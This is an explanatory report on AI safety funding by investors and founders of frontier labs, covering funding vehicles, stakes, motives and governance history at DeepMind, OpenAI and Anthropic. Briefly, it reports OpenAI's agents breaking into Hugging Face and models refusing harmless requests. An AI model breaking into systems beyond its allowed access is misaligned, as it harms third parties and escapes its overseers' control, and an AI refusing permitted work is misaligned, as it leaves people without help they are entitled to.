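# AI safety funding from founders and investors of frontier AI companies: motives, governance and influence

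## Who pays for AI safety research, and what do they own?

AI safety research is technical and policy work to stop advanced AI from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want), evaluation (testing what they can do), interpretability (working out what goes on inside them) and governance. AI companies do some of this work themselves, and governments pay for some. Charitable donors fund much of the rest, and several of the largest own, or have owned, part of a frontier lab (a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models).

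Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the clearest example. He was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and a nonvoting observer on its board, according to *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026), a New York Times article published the day Anthropic joined the stock market and reposted by Matrice Jacobine. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, also supply most of the money for Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025), a grantmaker that chooses recipients for donors' money. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient gave $36 million in November 2025 to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI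 brought in to analyse the breach, so an early Anthropic investor was helping to fund outside scrutiny of Anthropic's main competitor.

Here, a stake means any financial interest in an AI company, whether shares, options, or rights to receive shares. A conflict of interest exists when a private interest could sway a judgment that others trust someone to make for them, whether or not it does. It is unclear whether this definition covers Moskovitz and his wife, who moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot check who controls it or what it will fund. If it supports the causes the couple already supports, a higher Anthropic share price still means more money for things they care about. That interest is weaker than personal gain, but not obviously negligible.

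### How the money travels

The simplest route is a direct gift, in which the donor hands cash or shares to the charity that does the work.

A private foundation is a charity funded by one or a few donors, and US law requires it to pay out about 5% of its assets a year. Moskovitz and Tuna have one, Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own. In Stanford PACS's interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna said the couple instead worked with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to build a research team that other donors could also use. That team became Coefficient Giving, which Tuna chairs.

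A public charity normally has a broader base of support, and no fixed payout rule binds it. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds about a quarter of OpenAI, currently has this status. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, suspects that it will eventually become a private foundation. He said so in July 2026 in a public conversation with Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, which appeared as Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*

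Many newly rich AI employees are likely to use a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity. The donor puts in shares, takes the tax deduction immediately, and decides later where the money goes, with no required yearly payout. American donor-advised funds hold over $300 billion and pay out around a quarter of it a year, according to Fortune (August 2026). Reich calls them "a scandal", partly because the institution holding the account earns fees on whatever stays in it. Berger is less concerned, and puts the average payout at around 20%, well above the 5% typical of private foundations. Reich replies that some accounts sit untouched for a lifetime, which the average doesn't show.

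The newest vehicle is Public Benefit Fund, to which Anthropic committed 5% of its shares in October 2026, subject to stockholder approval. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes the fund as a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. Safety research is not the fund's main purpose. Anthropic keeps that work inside the company, on the grounds that it has commercial as well as public value.

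### The main funders and their stakes

Coefficient is by far the largest funder of outside safety work. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Not all of this is the couple's money. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, put Coefficient's total 2025 giving across all causes at over $1 billion, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

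*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) gives the best figure for Anthropic's founders. The seven have said they will give away 80% of their equity, a share worth $112 billion at the listing price. That implies they together hold about $140 billion, or roughly 9% of a company that the listing valued at $1.5 trillion.

| Funder | Main vehicle | Latest yearly AI safety giving | Stake in a frontier lab |
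|---|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Good Ventures, a private foundation, advised by Coefficient Giving | $351M in 2025, over $1B on track for 2026 (Coefficient totals, including other donors) | Early Anthropic investment, now in an unnamed nonprofit; size undisclosed |
| Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype | Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $35M in 2025; $20–40M planned for 2026 | Led Anthropic's first funding round; present size undisclosed |
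| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | Its own grants | About $30M in 2025; up to $100M planned for 2026 | Joined the same Anthropic round under an earlier name; present size undisclosed |
| Eric Schmidt, former head of Google | Schmidt Sciences | About $10M in 2025 | Joined the same Anthropic round; present size undisclosed |
| Elon Musk | Direct gifts and his foundation | No current figure documented | Controls SpaceX, which owns xAI |
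| Anthropic's founders | Personal pledges | Undisclosed | About 9% of Anthropic between them |
| Anthropic's staff | Donor-advised funds and direct gifts, which the company matches in shares | Undisclosed | Individual holdings undisclosed |
| OpenAI Foundation | Public charity | Perhaps $250M in 2026, by outside estimate | 26% of OpenAI |
| AI companies and their corporate investors | In-house research; contributions to joint funds | Undisclosed | The companies themselves; Amazon's share of Anthropic is undisclosed |
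| Governments | National institutes and research grants | No combined figure; the UK-led Alignment Project has £27M in total, some of it private | None documented for the UK or Canada |

Musk's documented giving to AI safety is mostly old. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with safety in its founding purpose, and Musk supplied about a third of the $137 million that donors gave it over the next four years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. He now has a rival lab through SpaceX, which owns xAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*.

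Corporate and government money also mix. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs a grant programme called the Alignment Project, and lists the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the programme's backers. Amazon does not disclose how much of Anthropic it owns, but a June 2026 article in Fortune cited estimates in the mid-to-high teens of percent, and reported that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its stake in a single quarter. A researcher with a grant from this government programme may therefore be partly funded by a frontier lab and one of its largest shareholders.

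No personal giving to AI safety research appears to be documented for the founders of Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman) or of newer labs such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. Their companies employ safety researchers, but that is corporate spending. The lack of a record is weak evidence that the founders give nothing, because donors can give through donor-advised funds without being named in any public filing.

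### How big the field is, and how much of it comes from donors with stakes

Nobody publishes a full budget for AI safety research, but the grantmakers' figures for 2025 add up to roughly $500 million, with a little double counting where one funder gives through another. Coefficient committed $351 million. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $60 million. Macroscopic, Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn's fund together gave about $75 million, and three smaller funds gave just under $20 million.

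The same sum for 2026 is roughly $1.75 billion, which is much larger but also much less certain. It includes over $1 billion from Coefficient, about $350 million from Longview if its first-half pace holds, perhaps $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation and $150 million from Macroscopic, Tallinn and Schmidt combined. Coefficient committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025. Researchers will spend less than the total in 2026 because it counts commitments, some of which cover several years. For example, Coefficient recently awarded more than $70 million to Redwood over two years and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

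Both totals exclude most government money and everything the labs spend on their own safety teams. That in-house spending could well be larger than all philanthropic funding combined, but the companies do not report it separately.

The share of AI safety funding that comes from donors with a stake in a frontier lab depends heavily on whether Moskovitz and Tuna are counted. If Good Ventures supplied four-fifths of Coefficient's AI safety money in 2025, as it did of Coefficient's giving overall, it gave about $280 million. With Tallinn, Macroscopic and Schmidt included, about 70% of the $500 million came from donors who hold or have held part of a frontier lab. Excluding Moskovitz and Tuna, because they gave their Anthropic shares away, lowers the figure to about 15%. Both figures are probably too low, because they leave out Longview's clients and Coefficient's other donors, whose holdings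 are mostly unknown. The higher figure seems the better guide to possible conflicts of interest, since the couple chose where their shares went and have not disclosed where that was.

### How much more could arrive

Stakes in AI companies have so far mattered more as a possible source of bias than as a source of cash. Coefficient's money comes overwhelmingly from Facebook shares. That may soon change, and the most widely read attempt to say by how much is a May 2026 essay by Nan Ransohoff, who runs public-goods work at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, added up three pools of charitable assets:

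- The OpenAI Foundation's 26% of a company then worth $850 billion, or about $220 billion.
- The Anthropic founders' pledges. She assumed that they owned 13% of a $900 billion company and would give away 80% of that, or about $90 billion.
- Anthropic employees' charitable accounts, at about $60 billion. An earlier estimate had put these at $20–40 billion when the company was worth $350 billion, so she regarded $60 billion as conservative.

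The total is about $370 billion. Ransohoff then assumed that donors would want to spend 10% a year, because foundations pay out 5–9% on average and donor-advised funds 20–25%. That gives $37 billion a year. If donors spent only 5%, the minimum for private foundations, the figure would be $18.5 billion. If both companies doubled in value and donors spent 15%, it would pass $100 billion. Americans together give around $600 billion a year to charity.

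Some of Ransohoff's figures are already out of date because of the listing. Anthropic ended its first day of trading worth $1.75 trillion, nearly double what she assumed, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. The founders' pledge grew much less, from $90 billion to $112 billion at the listing price, because they own a smaller share than she thought. There is also a new pool of money. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*, cites a TechCrunch estimate of $80 billion for the company's own fund, $23 billion in employee pledges and $53 billion in company matches. Replacing her figures with these, and leaving OpenAI's unchanged, raises the total to about $490 billion, or $49 billion a year at 10% and $24.5 billion at 5%. However, some of the pools may overlap, and the share price fell 13% on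 the second day.

Berger finds Ransohoff's estimate reasonable as an order of magnitude and thinks 10% "not a crazy assumption", but he worries about the wide range of possible outcomes. The total depends on the value of two volatile companies, and nobody has seen a surge like this before, so the early years are especially hard to predict. Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Berger has an interest in the matter, since Coefficient hopes to advise some of these donors, and Asterisk discloses that Coefficient funds the magazine. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* concludes that if AI shares crash, the budget for checking AI companies will shrink too.

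Reich thinks the estimate could be badly wrong in either direction. He says that in earlier waves of new wealth, even rich people who talked publicly about giving gave only about 1–1.5% a year. At that rate, $370 billion would yield $4–6 billion a year, but this is only loosely comparable to Ransohoff's estimate, because Reich's rate is for what wealthy people give and Ransohoff's is for what charitable vehicles pay out. Shares that go into donor-advised funds and foundations may also stay there unspent. But many of these donors believe that AI will transform the world within a decade or so. If they mean it, they have good reason to spend quickly, while the money can still affect the outcome.

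Only part of this money would go to AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation also funds life sciences and work on AI's economic effects, and charities working on global poverty and animal welfare are seeking donations from Anthropic's staff. Even Coefficient, which has cared about AI risk for a decade, put only about a third of its 2025 giving into AI safety. At that share, roughly $12 billion of $37 billion would go to AI safety, which is probably an overestimate for donors less interested in the subject.

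A scenario model in *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) gives a lower estimate of $6.84 billion a year from 2028, of which the field could responsibly use only $0.92 billion at first. The model defines the field narrowly and puts its 2025 funding at $0.22 billion, less than Coefficient alone reports. The $0.92 billion ceiling for 2028 is also below what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. Either much of Coefficient's spending falls outside the model's definition of AI safety, or the field is absorbing money faster than the model assumes it can.

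## How did safety donors come to hold shares in AI companies?

People worried about AI risk helped fund DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in their early years. They bought shares in DeepMind and Anthropic, and donated to OpenAI because it was a nonprofit with no shares to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic each grew partly out of disappointment with an older lab. Musk helped start OpenAI after Google bought DeepMind, and a group of OpenAI staff left to start Anthropic. Each time, funders hoped early involvement would give them some say over how the lab later handled safety.

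### DeepMind and its ethics board, 2011–2014

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general-purpose AI. Tallinn invested in about 2011, and Musk also bought shares before Google acquired the company. Neither man appears to have disclosed how much he paid. Musk told CNBC in 2014 that he had wanted to keep an eye on AI and was not looking for a return. Tallinn's published biographies describe him as a former "investor director" of DeepMind, which means he sat on its board and had a formal vote while the company was small.

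That vote ended when Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. DeepMind's founders had asked for an ethics board as a condition of the sale. Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine *1843* in 2019 that the two sides had signed an agreement giving the board control of any artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) that DeepMind built. On paper, this was a stronger power than any other funder or founder in this history obtained, because it covered the technology itself.

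The board seems to have done almost nothing. Google never published its membership or the agreement. Parmy Olson's 2024 book *Supremacy* describes a single meeting, held in 2015 at the headquarters of Musk's company SpaceX. DeepMind's leaders then spent years asking for more legal independence, and The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down. Tallinn and Musk presumably made a profit on their shares, but after the sale they had no way to enforce a promise that Google had made to DeepMind's founders.

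### Musk's gifts, 2015–2018

In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn had co-founded the year before. The institute held an open competition for research grants, received about 300 applications, and awarded roughly $7 million to 37 projects that July. Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million. This was one of the first sizeable grant programmes for AI safety, and most of the money went to academics.

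Musk got a seat on the institute's advisory board but no control over the institute. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Musk signed it the same month he incorporated xAI, a latecomer that a pause would have helped. But his 2015 gift is a poor explanation for the letter, because by 2023 the institute had a much larger donor, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, whose 2021 gift was worth over $600 million.

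OpenAI's launch in December 2015 was a bigger commitment. Its backers announced $1 billion in pledges, but donors eventually paid only $137 million, about a third of it from Musk. Their stated reason was that a lab with no need to make money could put the public first. Competition with Google also mattered. In a May 2015 email to Musk, later made public through litigation, Sam Altman suggested that someone other than Google should get to advanced AI first.

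Musk received no equity, but he co-chaired the board with Altman, and OpenAI depended on his money. According to emails and commentary that OpenAI published in 2024, its leaders decided in 2017 that they needed a for-profit company to raise enough capital. Musk asked for a majority of the shares, control of the board and the post of chief executive. When the others refused, he withheld funding, and he left the board in February 2018. OpenAI said at the time that his departure would avoid a conflict with Tesla's AI work. Musk disputes much of OpenAI's account, which is one party's case, and later sued over its turn to profit. Both sides agree that he had a great deal of influence but lost most of it when he stopped funding OpenAI.

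### Open Philanthropy's board seat at OpenAI, 2017–2021

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that Moskovitz and Tuna fund, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy's public write-up of the grant, states that Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy stated that it owned no equity in OpenAI and that the grant was "not an investment".

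Open Philanthropy made the grant mainly to gain a board seat. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this broader proposal. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from the work the money paid for. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within about 20 years, a leading lab would have far more influence over the outcome than a group working only on risk. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind were clearly leading labs. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research, study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

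Open Philanthropy also disclosed personal ties in the write-up. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Few funders publish anything so specific, and readers could consider these ties when judging the grant. However, Open Philanthropy did not describe anyone stepping out of the decision because of a conflict of interest, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the text before publication.

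Critics attacked the grant almost immediately. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that if the money was too small to matter much to OpenAI, then OpenAI must be getting something else, most obviously the endorsement of a leading safety funder. By his count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. His point about endorsement seems fair, but his premise about the money has not held up well. The $30 million looked minor next to $1 billion in pledges, but it equaled more than a fifth of the $137 million that donors actually paid.

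That lends weight to a different criticism, that the grant helped OpenAI move faster. Moskovitz replied in an online discussion that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round and created its for-profit arm somewhat earlier than 2019, or its other donors might have given more. He put the chance that OpenAI would never have started at "effectively 0%". Others replied that this was the wrong comparison, because the realistic alternative was an OpenAI with less money or worse terms, and asked why it would give up a board seat if it had equally good options. Moskovitz said that young organisations routinely offer seats to major backers, and that Altman had treated it more as a friendly invitation than a sale.

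He is probably right that OpenAI would have existed anyway. It is harder to say whether it would have progressed as quickly, and he is defending a grant made with his own money. If his main guess is correct, the grant may even have delayed OpenAI's shift to commercial work a little, but nobody has published the financial records that would settle this.

The evidence on what Karnofsky achieved is limited. Moskovitz wrote that he was unsure what he could legally share, but that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. Open Philanthropy had planned yearly informal reviews and a deeper one after three years to assess whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". It does not appear to have published any. During Karnofsky's time on the board, OpenAI adopted a charter with safety commitments,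 set up a for-profit arm with capped returns, and took $1 billion from Microsoft. It is unclear whether he changed any of these decisions.

Accounts of how the seat ended contradict each other. Some critics treat it as something that Open Philanthropy owned and then carelessly lost, while others assume that it passed automatically to Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst. The 2017 write-up supports neither version. It names Karnofsky personally and mentions no right to choose a successor, and the three years it specifies are for the payments. He stayed on the board until 2021, after the payments were due to end. Commenters on *Why aren't you freaking out about OpenAI*, a forum post from that period, worked out that he had gone only because OpenAI's website listed Toner and no longer listed him. Later press reports said that he had cited a potential conflict of interest, since Daniela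 Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to start Anthropic, and that he had recommended Toner. (He later joined Anthropic himself.)

So Open Philanthropy probably kept some informal influence over who filled the seat, but it had no legal claim to it. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. They had the formal power to do so, but staff and investors revolted, he returned within five days, and Toner left the board. Tallinn told Semafor afterwards that the episode showed how fragile such voluntary governance schemes are, and that the world should not rely on them.

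### Anthropic's first investors, 2021

The Amodeis and five colleagues founded Anthropic at the start of 2021 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Backing it therefore meant buying shares, which is how most safety donors with stakes today acquired them.

Anthropic announced in May 2021 that it had raised $124 million in a Series A, a young company's first large sale of shares to outside investors (Anthropic, 2021). Tallinn led the round. Moskovitz, Schmidt, the investor James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit now called Macroscopic, also invested. The company did not say how much each investor paid. It planned to spend the money on computing-heavy research into large AI systems that people could steer, interpret and rely on. Dario Amodei expected the company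 to "concentrate on research in the immediate term".

"Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," Moskovitz later said in a statement to The New York Times that Matrice Jacobine reposted. Tallinn has argued that Anthropic would have raised the money without him, perhaps at a better price, and that its founders did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to shape their early strategy. If so, the safety investors mainly gave Anthropic patience. Tallinn also concedes that their names may have helped it to recruit. That could matter more than the money, since a new lab competes for a small number of researchers, some of whom care a lot about who is behind it.

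The investors' formal powers look modest. Anthropic's announcement of the round does not mention any board seats, and Moskovitz was only a nonvoting observer. The clearest link between safety funders and the board is Luke Muehlhauser, who oversaw AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy. He was a full director until May 2024, when Anthropic said he was stepping down to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. It is unclear whether his seat was connected to the Series A. Two years after the Series A, Anthropic was more explicit about an ordinary venture capital firm, announcing that Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital had joined its board "in connection with the Series C round".

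There is no public record of Anthropic's first investors changing a company decision. The emphasis on research lasted a little under two years, until the company began selling access to its Claude models in March 2023. The investors may have slowed that shift or influenced choices that outsiders never heard about, but believing this requires trusting the people involved.

### FTX's $500 million, 2021–2024

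Anthropic's next large investor was Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and said he was making money in order to give it away, with AI risk among his main causes. According to Unchained, which reported on later court filings, an FTX subsidiary called Clifton Bay paid $500 million for its Anthropic shares in October 2021, about four times the total raised in the Series A. Anthropic announced the investment the following spring as part of a $580 million Series B led by Bankman-Fried. The other named investors included Tallinn, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and two of Bankman-Fried's senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh.

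The company said the money would pay for large-scale experiments on the safety properties of AI models. It did not mention voting rights, but Tallinn has said FTX's shares carried no votes, so FTX got very little formal power even though it supplied most of the money in the round. If the shares had carried votes, a bankruptcy administrator would later have inherited a large block of votes in Anthropic.

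FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 after it emerged that the company had misused customers' deposits. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. The shares passed to the bankruptcy estate, which had to repay creditors. The estate paused its first attempt to sell them in June 2023, after bidders had spent months examining Anthropic, according to Cryptonewz's *FTX Seeks to Sell 8% Stake in Anthropic for Sake of 'Shareholders'* (2024). By January 2024 new share issues had diluted the stake to 7.84%. The estate then asked the court for permission to try again. ABI's *FTX Gets Bankruptcy Court Approval to Sell Shares in AI Startup Anthropic* reports that a judge agreed after FTX reached a compromise with a group of customers who had objected.

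The FTX estate sold about two-thirds of the shares in March 2024, with an Abu Dhabi state investment company as the largest buyer. Lazurek (2024), in *FTX Sells Remaining Anthropic Shares for $450 Million*, reported that the estate sold the last 15 million that summer at $30 each, about a third of them to the venture capital firm G Squared. The sales raised about $1.3 billion, 2.6 times what FTX had paid. The sale price valued Anthropic at roughly $17 billion, compared with $1.5 trillion when it listed in November 2026. Even if later share issues had halved FTX's stake, it would have been worth nearly $60 billion at the listing price.

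None of the proceeds went to AI safety, although the investor had presented himself as one of the cause's largest future donors. A donor's shares can fund a cause only while the donor is solvent and willing to give, and the next owner has no obligation to support the same cause.

The collapse also hurt safety groups by disrupting FTX's charitable giving. The FTX Future Fund, launched in February 2022, had committed about $160 million by September to AI safety and other causes, such as preventing pandemics. Its staff resigned on 10 November and warned that many promised grants would probably never be paid. Some groups had already hired people or signed leases, relying on those promises.

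Groups that had received money from FTX risked having to return it. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems honest, said it would return a $1.25 million grant because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, agreed to repay all $26.8 million it had received from FTX in 2022. FTX's bankruptcy estate sought records from the Center for AI Safety about $6.5 million in payments.

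Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had lost funding, but paused most new commitments in this area while it worked out how much it could afford. As a result, safety research became even more dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, who by then owned shares in Anthropic.

### Where Moskovitz's shares went

Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) gives the only public figure for the couple's holding, a $500 million stake in Anthropic that they moved into a nonprofit vehicle, which would reinvest the returns. If the stake was worth $500 million at the transfer in early 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, it was a little under 1% of the company. At the listing price it would be worth around $12 billion before dilution, and probably somewhat less after it. This rough estimate fits the New York Times description of a stake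 worth billions.

Because the couple have not named the nonprofit, outsiders cannot tell whether it has sold any shares or how it votes. Its votes would matter little anyway. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, so the early investors could not outvote the founders even if they all acted together. A separate trust elects most of the board. The nonprofit can hold or sell its shares, and Moskovitz can speak in public. On the day of the listing, he said that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and every other company at the frontier should slow down.

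## Why would someone with a stake in AI pay for safety research?

Moskovitz has called for AI companies to slow down, which would probably lower the value of the shares he used to own. People rarely argue against their own financial interest unless they mean it, so his call is better evidence of motive than most of what donors say about themselves, though it would be stronger evidence if he still owned the shares.

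Most of what safety donors do doesn't clearly reveal their motives. A grant for alignment research could come from a sincere fear of AI, but also from a hope for better products or a better public image. Funders and their critics mention seven motives in particular, each of which would lead donors to act somewhat differently.

### Seven motives and how to test them

| Motive | Conduct it predicts | What would count against it |
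|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI is dangerous | Concern that predates the stake, and giving that continues when it threatens the stake's value | Giving that stops wherever it could hurt the share price |
| A voice inside the company | Requests for votes, board seats or regular access | Keeping shares that bring no access |
| A better product | Research on reliability and control that the company can use | Grants for slowing AI down |
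| Recruitment | Training programmes and prominent research teams close to the lab | Grants to people who urge researchers not to work there |
| Reputation | Publicity, and retreat when safety puts customers off | Anonymous gifts, or costly safeguards that nobody notices |
| Favourable regulation | Support for rules that burden rivals most | Support for rules that burden the donor's own lab most |
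| Tax relief | Gifts of shares that have risen a lot, in years of high income | Gifts that earn no deduction |

There is fairly good evidence that Tallinn funds safety research because he believes AI is dangerous. He put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, including AI companies, because he saw AI as a threat and hoped to steer it, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). His published funding priorities have included speed limits on AI development and a global off-switch, both of which would probably hurt Anthropic's shareholders. On the podcast Manifold, he called experiments at the frontier "completely reckless" while owning part of Anthropic, which runs them.

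Even this evidence may be consistent with a financial motive. The 2023 pause letter from Tallinn's Future of Life Institute covered only systems stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4. Anthropic had no model as strong as GPT-4 on the market and could have used the pause to catch up. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp who wants companies to stop building ever more capable AI, also doubts that the off-switch and speed limits would hurt the labs much, because he thinks they are so complicated that companies could accept them and undermine them later.

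We have less evidence about the motives of Anthropic's founders. According to Pollard, Jared Kaplan recalls that he and Dario Amodei spent a car journey as doctoral students discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. This suggests that they cared about giving long before they were rich, but Kaplan told the story in 2025, and it concerns charity in general. Amodei's stated reason for the founders' 80% pledge has little to do with safety research. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders can also withdraw the pledge. It will be much better evidence once they have handed over shares.

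Tallinn explains his investments mainly by the second motive, influence. He told Semafor, "I want to displace money that doesn't care," and he told the physicist Steve Hsu, who hosts Manifold, that he also wanted a voice in the companies. Open Philanthropy acted on the same motive when it obtained a board seat at OpenAI. Anthropic's first investors got much less formal power. When Hsu asked whether Tallinn visits the company to tell Amodei to stop, Tallinn said he does not try, because it would not work. By 2023 he thought his wider effort to steer AI had failed, according to Semafor. A wish for influence may therefore explain why he bought the shares, but it explains less well why he kept them, unless he could not sell. It also explains little about why he pays for research at outside nonprofits.

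The product motive is the hardest to separate from belief. Tallinn once donated money to Faculty, a commercial AI firm, which used it to hire several safety experts. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Fortune (2020) that the choice between safety and performance was a false one. Tallinn has come to see this overlap as a problem. He told Manifold that safety research is "a double-edged sword", because companies almost immediately use advances in safety to make AI more capable. For example, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed training on human feedback partly as safety work, and it later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

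A large shareholder could even recover the cost of a safety grant. Someone who owns 1% of a company worth $1.5 trillion would break even on a $10 million grant if the research raised the company's value by $1 billion, or less than 0.07%. But published research also helps competitors, and a donor who only wanted profit would do better to let the company pay, since it already has an incentive to fund profitable research. Grants for technical alignment work are therefore weak evidence for or against a profit motive, weaker than grants for work that no company can sell, such as campaigns for a slowdown.

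Recruitment and reputation matter mostly to the labs. The State of AI, a trade site, argues that talking about existential risk has served as "product differentiation" for Anthropic, and cites Coxon, an employee who joined because of the company's reputation for safety. Coxon told The Wall Street Journal that the safety work there is sincere but hard to protect while competitors are advancing. If he is right, the work is both sincere and commercially useful, so evidence for one motive is not evidence against the other. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes safety as central to Anthropic's brand and warns that a serious failure could damage business customers' trust.

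The best test of the reputation motive is what a company does when safeguards annoy its customers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic was trying to relax some safeguards on its Mythos and Fable models after customers complained about frequent refusals. This is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives unless it becomes clear which requests the models now accept. A company guarding its sales would respond this way, but a company that cared only about safety would also want to stop its models from refusing harmless requests.

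The State of AI says a stock market prospectus reveals more about risk than a company's other statements, because managers can be liable for what it contains. This is probably true, but lawyers also have a reason to list every imaginable danger, since disclosure protects the company from later lawsuits.

No funder appears to have named favourable regulation as a motive, and the accusation that safety money serves to shut out rivals depends on which laws the recipients supported. Tax relief is easier to assess. It surely affects when people give and through which vehicle, but it does not make giving profitable. At top US federal rates, a founder who sells $100 of shares that cost almost nothing keeps about $76. Giving the shares to charity instead saves at most about $35 in tax on other income, so the founder ends up at least $41 worse off. Gifts to other charities, such as opera houses, get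 the same relief, so it cannot explain why anyone chooses AI safety.

### Tallinn's case for investing in what he fears

Tallinn has given the fullest public defence of both investing in AI and funding safety work. In an online exchange with critics, he said his policy was roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute had in practice done something similar. He argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so without him Anthropic would have started with venture capital, as several other companies founded by former OpenAI staff did. He also argued that his giving rises with his wealth, and that the world needs his giving more if AI progresses faster.

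The first premise seems mostly right about the money. Ellen, one of the critics in the exchange, granted that by 2021 venture capitalists were probably interested enough for Anthropic to raise a few hundred million dollars without the safety donors. But a venture fund that loses its place in Anthropic to Tallinn can back another AI company, perhaps one that cares less about safety, and then the industry has more capital than it would have had without him. Tallinn told Manifold that he tries not to accelerate the companies he backs, and is therefore always a small investor. That is hard to reconcile with leading Anthropic's Series A, although the whole round was small by later standards.

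On the second premise, grants through Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund grew from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and he says those figures omit about half of his giving. He also says that cryptocurrency prices and the difficulty of selling private shares limit what he can give, so AI shares may have paid for little of this growth. He concedes that the policy works badly if AI transforms the world very soon, because he could not turn start-up shares into grants in time. Anthropic's listing eases that problem, but it came more than five years after he invested.

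Ellen objects mostly to the non-financial effects of investing. He argues that people can reasonably take an investment as an endorsement of the company, that investing makes it socially harder to criticise the company later, and that backing Anthropic added a competitor to a dangerous race. He would have preferred the safety community to agree not to help start another lab. He accepts that this would have alienated Anthropic's founders and that the community would have lost its influence there, along with any profits.

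Tallinn says the point about endorsement gave him pause in 2021, and that he discussed it at the time with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. He still invested, and it is not obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined. His case seems weakest on recruiting, where his name may have helped Anthropic, because a venture capitalist could have replaced his money but probably not his reputation among people worried about AI.

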